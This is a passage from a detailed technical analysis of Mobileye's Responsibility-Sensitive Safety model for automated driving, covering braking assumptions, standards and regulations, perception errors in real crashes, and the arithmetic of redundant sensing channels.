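A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to drive. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing it into many small pieces, called micro operational design domains, each with strict limits on conditions such as friction, slope and braking. One piece might cover dry, flat motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and another might cover any icy hill. Each piece has its own RSS proof, which uses the worst values inside that piece, and the car switches between pieces as conditions change. If no piece covers the current conditions, the car goes into a defensive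 mode, which usually means stopping.

Their example has both cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and it sorts conditions by how hard each car can brake. These are some of the resulting distances, in metres:

| Front car's braking | Own braking 0.05–0.1 g | Own braking 0.3–0.4 g | Own braking 0.6–1 g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3–0.5 g | 663.5 | 68.2 | 8.8 |
| 0.7–1 g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 |
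| Over 1 g | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 |

Each distance is calculated using the weakest braking in the rear car's range and the strongest in the front car's. The last row has no upper limit on the front car's braking, so the front car is treated as stationary. The distances range from 1.4 m to 727.2 m across all the conditions, and a single worst-case rule would require everyone to keep a distance of 727.2 m.

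The guarantee holds as firmly as before within each region, but the car may not have selected the right region. Koopman and colleagues anticipate the objection that this only moves the uncertainty elsewhere. They answer that it makes the uncertainty easier to handle, because it separates what engineers can prove from what the car has to estimate.

That is a real gain, but estimating friction is itself a hard perception task. A car can't observe friction directly, so it has to infer it from the look of the road, the temperature, the map and the response of its own brakes, which Koopman and colleagues suggest it might test occasionally. If it relies on a weather service, that service becomes critical to safety. They don't give a figure for how often a car would choose wrongly, but when it does, the gap it leaves can be much too short. A car that keeps 40.5 m because it is set to assume braking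 of 0.6 g or better, but can manage only 0.3 g, should have kept 100.1 m.

Even a correct switch can come too late. The RSS proof relies on the gap between cars shrinking gradually, but when a car crosses from dry road onto ice, the safe distance suddenly increases while the gap stays the same. The car may then be far too close even though no one broke a rule.

The vehicle therefore has to choose a region for the road it is about to reach. Koopman and colleagues suggest that it slow down before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it has detected no ice. They suggest combining such expectations as in Bayesian statistics, where evidence raises or lowers a prior belief. For example, the chance that a child will run into the road is low in the middle of the night and high just after a ball has rolled out. They leave the mathematics of these transitions to future work.

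### A standard without numbers

IEEE 2846, a technical standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), lists the minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in each of several driving situations. IEEE (2022) presented the list in an overview shortly before the standard was published. When a car is following another vehicle, the assumption is that the front vehicle brakes no harder than some maximum. For a vehicle behind, the assumptions limit its acceleration and response time and set a minimum for its braking. The standard gives these limits as symbols and does not specify their values.

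Choosing the values is the contentious part. The standard calls for "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate. That definition leaves room for quite different values. In a companion review of 30 technical documents, one source gave 4.6 m/s as the top speed of a jaywalker, while others gave 12.4 m/s, about as fast as a champion sprinter. German regulation fixes one value by letting a self-driving car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would require a gap of 45.4 m in the worked example.

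IEEE lists the 2022 edition of IEEE 2846 as active, with no revision under way and one amendment, 2846a-2025, which adds lane changes and more types of road user. A separate guide, IEEE 3321, describes ways to choose and check the values. IEEE (2026) names eight voting members of the working group, including Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox. Mobileye is not among them. The working group says that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and that complying with it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

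### What regulators use instead

*UN Regulation No. 157*, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's rules on automated lane keeping, uses driver models mainly to decide which crashes an automated car should be able to avoid. One model represents a competent and careful human who takes 0.4 seconds to judge a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g in a further 0.6 seconds. If this driver would have avoided the crash, the automated system must avoid it too. The model assumes a friction coefficient of 1.0, which corresponds to a good dry road.

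The regulation's original text, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, sets a time gap for ordinary following that depends only on the car's own speed. At 60 km/h the gap is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m. With the numbers from the worked example, RSS would require 30.2 m behind a car at the same speed, and more behind a slower one.

*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared RSS with the regulation's models on 99 sharp cut-ins from drone recordings of German motorways. The human drivers had avoided a collision every time, so a good model should classify all 99 as avoidable. RSS did, as did the researchers' own fuzzy safety model, which brakes gently at first and harder as the risk grows. The careful-driver model wrongly classified 9 as unavoidable,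 and a simpler formula from the same regulation wrongly classified 14.

The simulated RSS car did crash in a few very fast runs, in which B was set to 6 m/s² and the car ahead braked much harder than that. A higher B would have prevented those crashes, but it isn't clear that changing B would prevent another group. In these, a slower car just ahead in the next lane drifts across so gradually that the RSS car would get past in time if it held its speed. Instead it brakes and the two collide, because the version of RSS that Mattas and colleagues simulated requires a car that isn't moving sideways to respond by braking. These collisions don't contradict the theorem, since the drifting car is at fault.

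Mattas and colleagues also looked at 243,897 pairs of vehicles in neighbouring lanes where neither changed lane. RSS braked in 786 cases and the fuzzy model in 15,782, though RSS braked much harder. They preferred the fuzzy model, which was their own, and it went into the proposal to amend the regulation. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) finds that the two driver models in the amended text do not behave like the competent and careful drivers they are meant to represent.

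On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules are built around a safety case, a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to a session report on the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of cars in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer that based its safety case on RSS would presumably have to defend the values it chose for b and B.

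## What happens to the guarantee when perception is wrong

Besides the braking values, the guarantee depends on an accurate description of the scene. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list four kinds of error in that description:

- a missed object
- a ghost, meaning an object that isn't there
- a wrong measurement, where the software detects a real object but misjudges its position or speed
- a wrong meaning, where the software detects a real object but misinterprets it, for example by taking a red traffic light for a green one

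Many such errors are harmless. The paper classifies an error as safety-critical if it changes the RSS verdict. In a safety-critical miss, a dangerous situation looks safe, so the car doesn't respond when it should. In a safety-critical ghost, a safe situation looks dangerous, so the car brakes unnecessarily. A safety-critical miss can occur even when the car detects every object, for example if it overestimates the speed of the vehicle ahead.

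On a single-lane road, the guarantee holds even with imperfect perception, as long as the car never makes a safety-critical miss, which means judging a dangerous situation to be safe. Without such misses, the car starts its response on time and doesn't stop braking too early, so the proof by induction still holds.

### How each error enters the proof

RSS does not limit a car's acceleration in response to a road user that perception has missed. The induction assumes that the rear car responds when the situation becomes dangerous, but the car can't respond to a vehicle it hasn't detected, so that step of the proof fails. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) would hit an undetected stationary car without slowing down, even though it had followed RSS towards every road user it had detected.

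Misses can also be brief. The system in the 2017 paper makes a new decision every tenth of a second, during which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 2 m. If the software misses a stationary car for one cycle, just as the gap becomes unsafe, the response starts 2 m late. If it misses the car for a full second, the response starts 20 m late, and braking at 4 m/s² then leads to a collision at about 46 km/h.

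Wrong measurements enter through the safe-distance formula. The formula subtracts the front car's braking distance, so a front car that seems faster than it is gets credit for braking distance it doesn't have. If its real speed is u and the software reports û, the computed safe distance is too short by

(û² − u²)/(2B).

The safe distance in the worked example was 40.4 m. If the software reports that the front car is travelling at 20 m/s when it is actually travelling at 18 m/s, the rear car needs 4.75 m more than the computed distance. If the front car is actually stationary, the rear car needs 25 m more.

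The table shows what happens when the rear car starts to respond at the distance it calculates to be safe and then does only what the rules require. If the front car is moving, it brakes at 8 m/s².

| Error | Gap needed | Real gap when the response starts | Collision speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front car doing 18 m/s, read as 20 | 45.1 m | 40.4 m | 22 km/h |
| Gap read as 5 m longer than it is | 40.4 m | 35.4 m | 23 km/h |
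| Own speed of 20 m/s, read as 19 | 40.4 m | 34.8 m | 24 km/h |
| Stationary car, read as doing 20 m/s | 65.4 m | 40.4 m | 51 km/h |
| Stationary car, not detected | 65.4 m | No response | 72 km/h |

An error of 1 m/s in the car's own speed changes the required gap more than twice as much as the same error in the front car's speed, though a car's own speed is much easier to measure. The effect of misjudging the front car's speed grows with speed. At 30 m/s, an overestimate of 2 m/s makes the gap 7.25 m too short. The guarantee still holds if the software underestimates the front car's speed. If the front car is doing 20 m/s and the software reports 18, the rear car stays 4.75 m further back than it has to.

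Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect reasonable measurement errors to cause few safety-critical mistakes, because a car that aims for a comfortable ride usually stays well beyond the minimum safe distance. That seems plausible on an open road, but the extra room is probably smallest in dense traffic. It also isn't part of the guarantee, because it comes from the driving policy, and the theorem allows the car to follow at the minimum distance.

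A ghost, an object the car detects that isn't there, adds an upper limit on acceleration, which can't conflict with the others. If the car brakes no harder than B, a driver who runs into the back of it is at fault.

The crash can happen all the same. Suppose a driver is following one second behind at 20 m/s and needs 1.15 seconds to start braking, like the careful driver in the UN regulation. If both cars brake at 8 m/s², the second runs out of road 3 m too soon and hits the first at 25 km/h. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a paper from Intel, treats ghosts mainly as a source of discomfort, since unnecessary braking causes no crash so long as other drivers keep a safe distance. The same paper says that human drivers often follow too closely. The 2017 paper is more careful here and counts hard braking for a ghost as a possible danger at high speed with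 a car behind. (A ghost that never goes away has a duller effect. RSS forbids a stationary car to set off in a dangerous situation, so the car stays where it is.)

In an error of meaning, the car may measure every position and speed correctly but apply the wrong rule to them. For example, RSS uses traffic lights to decide which route has priority at a junction. A car that mistakes its red light for green expects the cross traffic to stop, while the drivers on the other road, who have a green light, expect the car to stop. The rule that right of way is given, not taken, offers some protection, because the car must still yield to a crossing vehicle if it detects that vehicle early enough.

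An error about how a situation arose can have a similar effect. If the car is closing on a vehicle in its own lane, but the software wrongly infers that the vehicle drifted in from the next lane, it may detect the danger and still assign the other driver the duty to respond. Only the car's general duty to avoid a crash when it can would then require it to brake.

### Five metres at a distance of 150

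Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example of a small error with a large effect. A car is travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. If that vehicle is in the car's lane and there is no time to change lanes, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² or more. If the vehicle is at the side of the road, the car can carry on. The two positions are 5 m apart, so an error of about 3.3% of the distance puts the stopped vehicle in the wrong lane. For comparison, they consider an accuracy of 10% feasible, which is 15 m at this range, and call an accuracy of 10 cm unrealistic for reasonably priced sensors.

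The paper concludes that engineers have been measuring the wrong thing, and proposes measuring sideways position in lane widths. A typical lane is about 3.5 m wide, so a sideways error of 5 m is about 1.4 lanes, which is clearly large.

This example comes from the paper's discussion of comfort, but it soon becomes a safety issue. With the braking and response figures from the worked example, a car travelling at 30 m/s has a safe distance of 135.4 m from a stationary vehicle, so the situation at 150 m isn't yet dangerous. The car covers the difference in half a second, and if the software still places the stationary vehicle in the wrong lane by then, the error is a safety-critical miss.

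Even a safety-critical miss need not cause a crash. If the car can brake at 8 m/s², it can still stop from about 75 m away, which gives the software two more seconds to correct the error. So safety-critical misses should be more common than the crashes they cause.

### Why the filter can't catch the mistake

In Mobileye's test cars in Jerusalem, a learned driving policy proposed actions and an RSS layer rejected any that would break the RSS rules (Shashua, 2018, *If You Can Drive in Jerusalem You Can Drive (Almost) Anywhere*). The RSS layer can check a proposed action only against the perceived scene.

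If the perception software misses a stationary car, it produces the same description as it would if the road were empty. Any filter that works from that description alone must give the same answer in both cases. Since it should approve 20 m/s on the empty road, it also approves 20 m/s towards the stationary car. A better proof or a more careful implementation wouldn't prevent this.

Some perception errors can be detected because they make the readings inconsistent. If the software reports that a stationary car is moving at 20 m/s, the same speed as the car behind it, the gap between them should stay constant. Successive readings will instead show it shrinking by 2 m every tenth of a second, and a program that compared them could raise an alarm. Strauss and Mitsch point out that even after a safety proof, someone still has to detect during the drive when the proof applies. Their monitor does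 this by comparing the cars' motion with the model's assumptions. This approach can't detect a car that is missing from every reading, because it relies on readings that contradict each other.

Repeated measurement only partly corrects perception errors. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* distinguishes sensor noise from errors that come from a wrong model of the environment, and argues that both impair the proof. Noise averages out, but there is always some chance that a run of bad readings will cause an accident. Reducing that chance to 10⁻⁹ per hour might take more readings than a moving car has time for. At ten readings a second, a response time of half a second allows five. Averaging five independent readings reduces the noise by a little more than half, but does not reduce an error that all five share.

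### The charge that RSS only moves the problem

A common criticism of RSS is that it proves the safety of the planning software and leaves the hard problem to perception. Ars Technica made a version of this criticism in *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars* (2018), arguing that even if the mathematics is impeccable, the model may rest on false assumptions, engineers may make mistakes when coding it, and a car can fail in many ways that the model doesn't cover. Ars Technica was especially sceptical of Mobileye's plan to show that perception is reliable by testing separate sensor systems.

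Koopman had raised similar doubts in an October 2017 interview with the trade publication EE Times, which Ars Technica quotes. He praised Mobileye for setting out its assumptions, but said that someone would have to show that they hold in practice, and that some assumptions the company didn't realise it had made were almost certainly false. Some early critics had concerns other than perception. Yoshida (2017), in *Experts Weigh in on Mobileye's AV Safety Model*, reports people asking what right an industry has to define safety for its own products, and whether safety and fault are the same thing.

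Intel put the same point more favourably. According to Weast, if nothing else on the vehicle fails and other road users stay within the assumed limits, only sensing failures could lead to an incident. This also assumes that the RSS software has no bugs. A week after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, Mobileye's Shashua (2018), in *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts*, called detecting and classifying objects a challenging task and warned newcomers that neural networks had not made it simple.

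Mobileye replies that it separated the two problems on purpose, because engineers can check perception against a ground truth and count its errors offline. It adds that its driver-assistance systems in customers' cars provide data from billions of miles for such tests.

The criticism is correct, but every self-driving car needs accurate perception, and RSS doesn't add to that requirement. RSS reduces bad decisions, the other main source of crashes, and lets engineers tell which perception errors matter. Weast points out that researchers usually rank detection software by its accuracy on a fixed dataset. A system scores lower for missing an object 50 m off the side of the road, even though no safe driver would have responded to it. With RSS, an engineer can check at each moment of a recording whether a perception error changed the required response.

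The criticism does apply to Mobileye's larger claim. When announcing the Jerusalem fleet, Shashua promised a verifiable thousandfold improvement in safety without billions of miles of testing on public roads. The theorem can't supply that figure, which has to come from measured perception errors. To obtain it with a realistic amount of data, Mobileye relies on a separate argument about redundant sensors.

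Ars Technica also suspected that Mobileye had a commercial reason to want an alternative to road testing. Waymo can open a taxi service in one sunny suburb and expand from there, while Mobileye sells to car makers, whose customers expect to drive everywhere. Even if that was the reason, it doesn't affect whether the alternative works.

### How well perception can be tested offline

Mobileye's reply is strongest for its own example, whether there is a car ahead. But the 2017 paper's description of the scene also includes rights of way, temporary signs and police activity, and the paper lists pedestrians' intentions among the things that cameras help to interpret. Two people could easily disagree about whether someone at the kerb means to cross. RSS was designed to avoid relying on such guesses, but applying it does require knowing who has priority.

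Offline testing also relies on recordings of people driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose these because recordings of the self-driving car's own policy would have to be remade whenever the policy changed. They concede in a footnote that the car's actions may change what its sensors pick up, but they expect this effect to be minor for any reasonable policy and propose altering the recordings to imitate other situations.

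That is probably right for ordinary driving, but it is less convincing for the moments just after a miss. A person who notices a stopped car slows down, so the recordings will contain few views of a stopped car from 40 m away at 72 km/h. But the software has to interpret such a view if it missed the car at 65 m.

The definition of a failure is a further difficulty, because Mobileye and Intel have used at least four:

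| Source | What counts as a perception failure |
| --- | --- |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, 2017 | A dangerous situation that looks safe, or the reverse |
| Shashua, May 2018 | A sensor problem that would probably result in a death |
| Weast, 2020 | A sensing failure that could leave the car unable to comply with RSS |
| Mobileye's page on safety methodology | An error that inevitably leads to a crash |

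Suppose the software places the stopped vehicle from the earlier example in the wrong lane until the vehicle is 80 m away, then corrects the error in time for an emergency stop. This is a failure under the 2017 definition but not under the later one on Mobileye's methodology page. The same software would therefore have a longer mean time between failures under the later definition, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

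The word "inevitably" also weakens the case for offline testing. The recording shows a human driver who didn't crash. To decide whether the error would inevitably have led to a crash, an engineer has to work out what the self-driving car would have done next, which depends on its driving policy. The 2017 definition in Mobileye's own model is the better test here because it requires only the positions and speeds at the time.

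### A red light in Jerusalem

In May 2018, at a press event for Mobileye's new fleet, one of the cars drove through a red light with an Israeli television crew's cameras on board. Nobody was hurt. The fleet used RSS, and Shashua's announcement described both the policy that proposed actions and the layer that approved them as fully operational.

In Bloomberg's *Why Intel’s Mobileye Blew a Red Light While Showing Off Its Ride* (2018), Shashua explains that the car's camera correctly identified the light as red, but the car relied instead on signals from a wireless transponder on the traffic light, and the crew's transmitters had disrupted those signals. He said Mobileye had corrected the mistake and was improving the shielding of the car's computers. According to an EE Times article quoted in Image Sensors World's *Mobileye Autonomous Car Fails in Demo* (2018), Mobileye itself had installed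 the transponder on the demonstration route for extra safety. Shashua's announcement had described the fleet as powered only by cameras.

On this account, the camera software made no error. The driving policy received a wrong description because of a decision about which source to trust, so an offline test of the camera software would have missed the problem. This supports analyst Sam Abuelsamid's remark to Ars Technica that combining several systems multiplies the ways they can fail.

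The incident doesn't contradict the theorem. There was no collision, and RSS has no rule against running a red light as such, because the light only determines who has priority over whom. If nobody is on the crossing road, or could be hidden there, a car can run a red light and comply with RSS throughout. What the incident does show is that an RSS layer can be working while the car acts on a false description of a traffic light. (The evidence for the cause comes from Mobileye itself.)

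Two weeks later, Israel's transport ministry told Mobileye that its test drivers could be held personally accountable for their cars' traffic violations, according to an anonymous ministry source cited in *Israel Warns Mobileye its Drivers Are on the Hook for Violations* (Hadar, 2018).

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the car's software as Uber's own developmental system in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Nothing connects that system with RSS, so the crash is not evidence for or against the theorem, but it is useful as a well-documented perception failure.

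IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the radar detected her about six seconds before the impact, and the lidar soon afterwards. But the software couldn't classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. For the next five seconds it switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever it chose vehicle or bicycle, it assumed she was travelling in the next lane, in the same direction as the car. It identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, according to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019).

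The car hit her at 39 mph, or 17.4 m/s. At that speed, a car travels 21 m in 1.2 seconds. Stopping would have taken about 28 m, with almost 9 m covered during a half-second response time and 19 m while braking at 8 m/s², so the car could no longer stop in time.

RSS requires a car to stop for a pedestrian who has entered the road if it still can. With the figures from the worked example, a car at this speed needs about 51 m to stop, and the car was that far from Herzberg three seconds before the impact. The radar had already detected her by then, so an RSS car with an accurate description of the scene should have been braking.

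With Uber's description, RSS might have placed no limit on the car, because a bicycle that keeps to the next lane is at a safe sideways distance. This depends largely on whether the RSS layer would have received Herzberg's measured sideways movement or the path that the software assumed from its label for her. Weast suggests that when the label keeps changing, the car should use worst-case values that cover whatever the object might be. That could have helped here if the possibilities included a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

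Mobileye is right that this error has a ground truth, since anyone looking at the road would have agreed that a person was on it. But an offline test would have caught the error only if somebody had recorded people crossing away from crosswalks and labelled them as pedestrians, and Uber's design did not account for people crossing there.

Mobileye filmed the police video from a television screen, ran its driver-assistance software on the footage, and obtained a clear detection about one second before the impact. Shashua presented this as evidence of the company's experience. The poor picture makes the result more impressive, but a car at 39 mph travels only about 17 m in one second, which is too short a distance to stop in. The result also comes from a single test on a clip chosen after the crash.

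In its summary, the NTSB gives the probable cause of the crash as the human operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone, and lists Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. The NTSB therefore did not treat the crash as purely a software failure.

### Robotaxi crashes since 2023

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it.

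Cruise's software has no known link to RSS. Under RSS, the robotaxi would probably not have been at fault for the first impact if it had braked as soon as it could. The rule against setting off in a dangerous situation would have prevented the dragging, but only if the robotaxi's description of the scene had included the woman underneath it.

Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, mentions this case when discussing how robotaxis distribute risk. He also uses crashes into a utility pole and an articulated bus to illustrate that nobody can completely define a car's operating environment in advance. He suggests that the public judges each crash by whether a human driver would have avoided it. Perception failures do badly by that standard because human drivers rarely fail to see something as large as a bus.

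The RSS theorem covers only encounters between road users, so it does not apply to the pole. The bus is a road user, but it may not fit the way RSS describes vehicles. In the 2017 paper, the software represents each vehicle as a box with one speed and one acceleration. When an articulated bus turns a corner, its front and rear sections point in different directions and move at different speeds, so a single box with one speed cannot describe it correctly.

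## Mobileye's separate case that its perception is reliable

To guard against perception errors, Mobileye builds and combines several perception systems, none good enough alone, so that a single failure shouldn't cause a crash. If two systems rarely fail together, engineers can test each one on a modest amount of data and estimate the reliability of the whole by multiplying their failure rates. Since 2017 the company has changed the number of systems, the rule for combining them and its target failure rate, but it still calculates reliability this way.

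### Three systems and a vote

The 2017 paper also applies its target of 10⁻⁹ per hour to accidents caused by sensing mistakes. Testing one perception system to that level would take more than 10⁹ hours of recordings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the average American drives less than 300 hours a year, so that much recording would equal a year's driving by 3.3 million cars.

They propose building three subsystems instead, each engineered independently and based on a different technology. Each subsystem judges whether the current situation is dangerous in the RSS sense, and the car goes by the majority. Let p be the highest probability, in an hour of driving, that any one subsystem makes a safety-critical miss, and suppose the same limit holds for safety-critical ghosts. The bound for the combined system then takes four steps:

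1. The car overlooks a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of this is at most the sum of the chances for the three pairs.
2. If the subsystems fail independently, the chance that both members of a pair miss is at most p². Real subsystems may share some weaknesses, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for a factor c and assume that the chance is at most cp². They call such a pair one-sided c-approximately independent. (It is one-sided because it does no harm if the two fail together less often than chance would suggest.)
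3. Adding up the three pairs gives at most 3cp² for misses.
4. The same steps give at most 3cp² for ghosts, so the chance of a critical mistake of either kind is at most 6cp².

The sum counts the case in which all three subsystems miss three times instead of once, so the bound is slightly too high. If the subsystems are independent and each misses with probability p, the exact probability that at least two miss is 3p² − 2p³, and the last term is negligible when p is small.

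With c = 1, setting 6p² equal to 10⁻⁹ gives p ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so each subsystem may make one miss and one ghost every 77,000 hours. This is the basis for the claim that about 10⁵ hours of data are enough. Some 330 Americans together drive that much in a year, while 10⁹ hours would take 3.3 million.

By the paper's own reasoning about test miles, 10⁵ hours looks a little optimistic, because a clean record that short could be luck. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, testers would need about 230,000 hours without a miss and as many without a ghost, though the same recordings can serve for both. That is still thousands of times less than testing the whole system directly would take.

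The result is more sensitive to c. This table shows what each subsystem must achieve for the combined system to reach 10⁻⁹ per hour:

| c | Permitted rate of misses, and of ghosts | Mean time between misses, and between ghosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 77,000 hours |
| 10 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | 245,000 hours |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | 775,000 hours |
| 1,000 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | 2.4 million hours |

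The required time grows only with the square root of c, so a moderate tendency for subsystems to fail together increases it only moderately. But c can be far larger than 1,000. If two subsystems always failed together, c would be 1/p, and voting would give no benefit. Testing the subsystems one at a time doesn't reveal c, and 10⁵ hours is too short to count joint failures. In that time, a given pair would be expected to miss together about 0.00002 times if c = 1 and 0.002 times if c = 100, so testers would almost certainly see no joint misses in either case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend a small c by reasoning about how the sensors work, for example that fog tends to make a camera miss objects and a lidar report objects that aren't there.

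The answer also depends on what counts as one trial. The paper gives its target per hour but doesn't specify how long one of its "examples" lasts. If each of the car's ten decisions a second counted as a separate trial, the same arithmetic would require only about 410 hours of data. That figure isn't credible, because consecutive camera frames are nearly identical and so aren't separate tests. Hour-long trials are the cautious choice, since they treat two misses forty minutes apart as simultaneous.

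Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also discuss ghosts in bad weather. In heavy fog, they expect the affected subsystem to classify any high speed as dangerous, so the car will slow down, and an emergency stop from low speed is harmless. This argument doesn't quite fit the voting rule they analyse, under which the other two subsystems would outvote a lone lidar. For the argument to work, the driving policy would have to slow the car on one subsystem's warning.

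They also don't say which three subsystems would vote. The sensing system they describe consists of cameras, a combined radar and lidar system, and a map that Mobileye builds from data collected by customers' cars. The map shows lanes and road edges but not other vehicles. Unless radar and lidar vote separately, only two subsystems can detect whether there is a car ahead, so there is no majority when they disagree.

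### Two smartphones

By March 2018, Mobileye was building two sensing subsystems, called channels, that each produce a full description of the scene. One used only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. The alternative was to fuse data from all the sensors into a single description, which Shashua called good for comfort but bad for safety. Fusion can make the description more accurate, but engineers then have only one system to test and no separate failure rates to multiply.

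Mobileye named the design True Redundancy. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), Mobileye describes it as two completely separate self-driving systems and promises a car that is safer and on the road sooner. The promise of an earlier arrival comes from the testing argument. Shashua gave new numbers for that argument the same year in *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, published by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, an industry group.

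Shashua starts from the human crash rate of about one every 50,000 hours. This is twenty times the rate of fatal accidents in the 2017 paper because it also includes non-fatal crashes. The target for the self-driving car is a thousand times better, or one crash every 50 million hours. An operator might want such a high target because a large fleet drives so many hours. If 100,000 robotaxis each drive five hours a day, they cover 500,000 hours daily. The operator would then have a crash every day if the cars were ten times better than human drivers, and one every hundred days if they met the target.

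Driving 50 million hours to check this would be impractical. Waymo's 271.3 million miles without a human driver come to only about 9 million hours at 30 miles an hour. Shashua addresses the problem by analogy with someone who carries two smartphones with different operating systems. Each phone crashes now and then, but the chance that both crash at once is the product of the two separate chances, which is tiny.

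Two independent channels that each fail once in about 7,100 hours would both fail in the same hour only once in about 50 million hours. Shashua claims that tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate each channel. The arithmetic supports this if the channels are independent, since about 21,000 hours without a failure would give 95% confidence that a channel fails no more than once in 7,100 hours.

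The analogy leaves out an important difference between phones and perception. When a phone crashes, its owner can see that it has failed and switch to the other one. But a camera channel that has missed a stopped lorry still produces a normal description of an empty road. If the radar and lidar channel reports a lorry, the car can detect that the two disagree but not which one is wrong, so it needs a rule for deciding.

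The obvious rule is to brake if either channel reports danger. Let m and n be the two channels' miss rates per hour and g and h their ghost rates. With independent channels, the car then overlooks a danger at a rate of

m × n,

but brakes for a ghost at a rate of roughly

g + h.

The channels' miss rates multiply because the car misses an object only if both channels miss it, while their ghost rates add because a ghost in either channel makes the car brake. If the car braked only when both channels agreed, the ghost rates would multiply and the miss rates would add, which is worse. The table compares the rules for channels that each make one miss and one ghost every 10,000 hours (10⁻⁴ per hour).

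| Rule | Misses per hour | Ghosts per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One channel alone | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Two channels, either can trigger braking | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two channels, both must agree | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Three channels, any can trigger braking | 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three channels, two must agree | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Only two-out-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error. Shashua has since made a similar point about ghosts. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond" / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*, he warned that if any one of three sensors can trigger braking, unnecessary braking becomes three times as likely.

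If each of Mobileye's two channels produced a critical ghost every 7,100 hours, a car that braked when either one detected an obstacle would brake unnecessarily about once every 3,500 hours. An average American driver would experience this once in twelve years, but it would happen about 140 times a day across the fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, sometimes with another vehicle close behind.

### How the burden falls on perception

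On its methodology page, Mobileye keeps the two channels and says more about how perception and driving policy share responsibility for the total. Failure rates add up, so the rate for the whole car is

perception failures + policy failures + everything else,

and its mean time between failures is one divided by that sum. Because Mobileye wants RSS to bring the middle term to zero, perception failures are, apart from broken hardware and the like, the only ones that anyone has to estimate statistically.

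Mobileye's current definition covers only errors that inevitably lead to a crash. This leaves out most ghosts, because needless braking rarely makes a crash inevitable. The 2017 bound gave ghosts the same weight as misses, which is why it contains a 6 rather than a 3. The two-channel design looks better under the newer definition than under the old one, because it reduces misses but makes ghosts more common. The methodology page correctly applies the multiplication only to missed objects, but it doesn't mention that the two channels' ghost rates add.

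If the car in front brakes harder than RSS assumes, or another driver runs a red light and hits the automated car, neither perception nor the policy has failed by Mobileye's definitions. Human crash statistics generally include people who were hit through no fault of their own. A perception MTBF of 50 million hours therefore wouldn't mean 50 million hours between crashes, and comparing it directly with the human figure of 50,000 hours makes the automated car look safer than it is.

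Mobileye also builds redundancy into each channel by solving the same task with different algorithms. For example, the camera channel detects vehicles by their appearance in a single image and, separately, by triangulation between several cameras. This should catch some errors of interpretation, but it helps less with a dirty lens or low sun, which can affect both methods.

A billion miles of Mobileye's driver-assistance data comes to 33 million hours at 30 miles an hour, far more than the argument requires. But the driver-assistance systems rely mainly on cameras, and the 2017 paper notes that few cars carry lidar. The data can therefore support a failure rate for the camera channel, while Mobileye has to establish the rate for the radar and lidar channel largely with its own test vehicles. Since the calculation multiplies the two rates, its result is no more reliable than the less thoroughly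 tested rate.

The page proposes that regulators set the acceptable mean time between failures, and suggests starting at roughly the human level. This starting point is a thousand times less demanding than Shashua's 2020 target.

### Primary, guardian and fallback

In November 2024 Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, with their Mobileye colleagues Moran Molnar, Ilai Granot and Almog Shany, published a paper on the safety architecture of self-driving systems. aeemobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* summarises the paper's two requirements as a mean time between failures at least as good as that of human drivers and no unreasonable risks.

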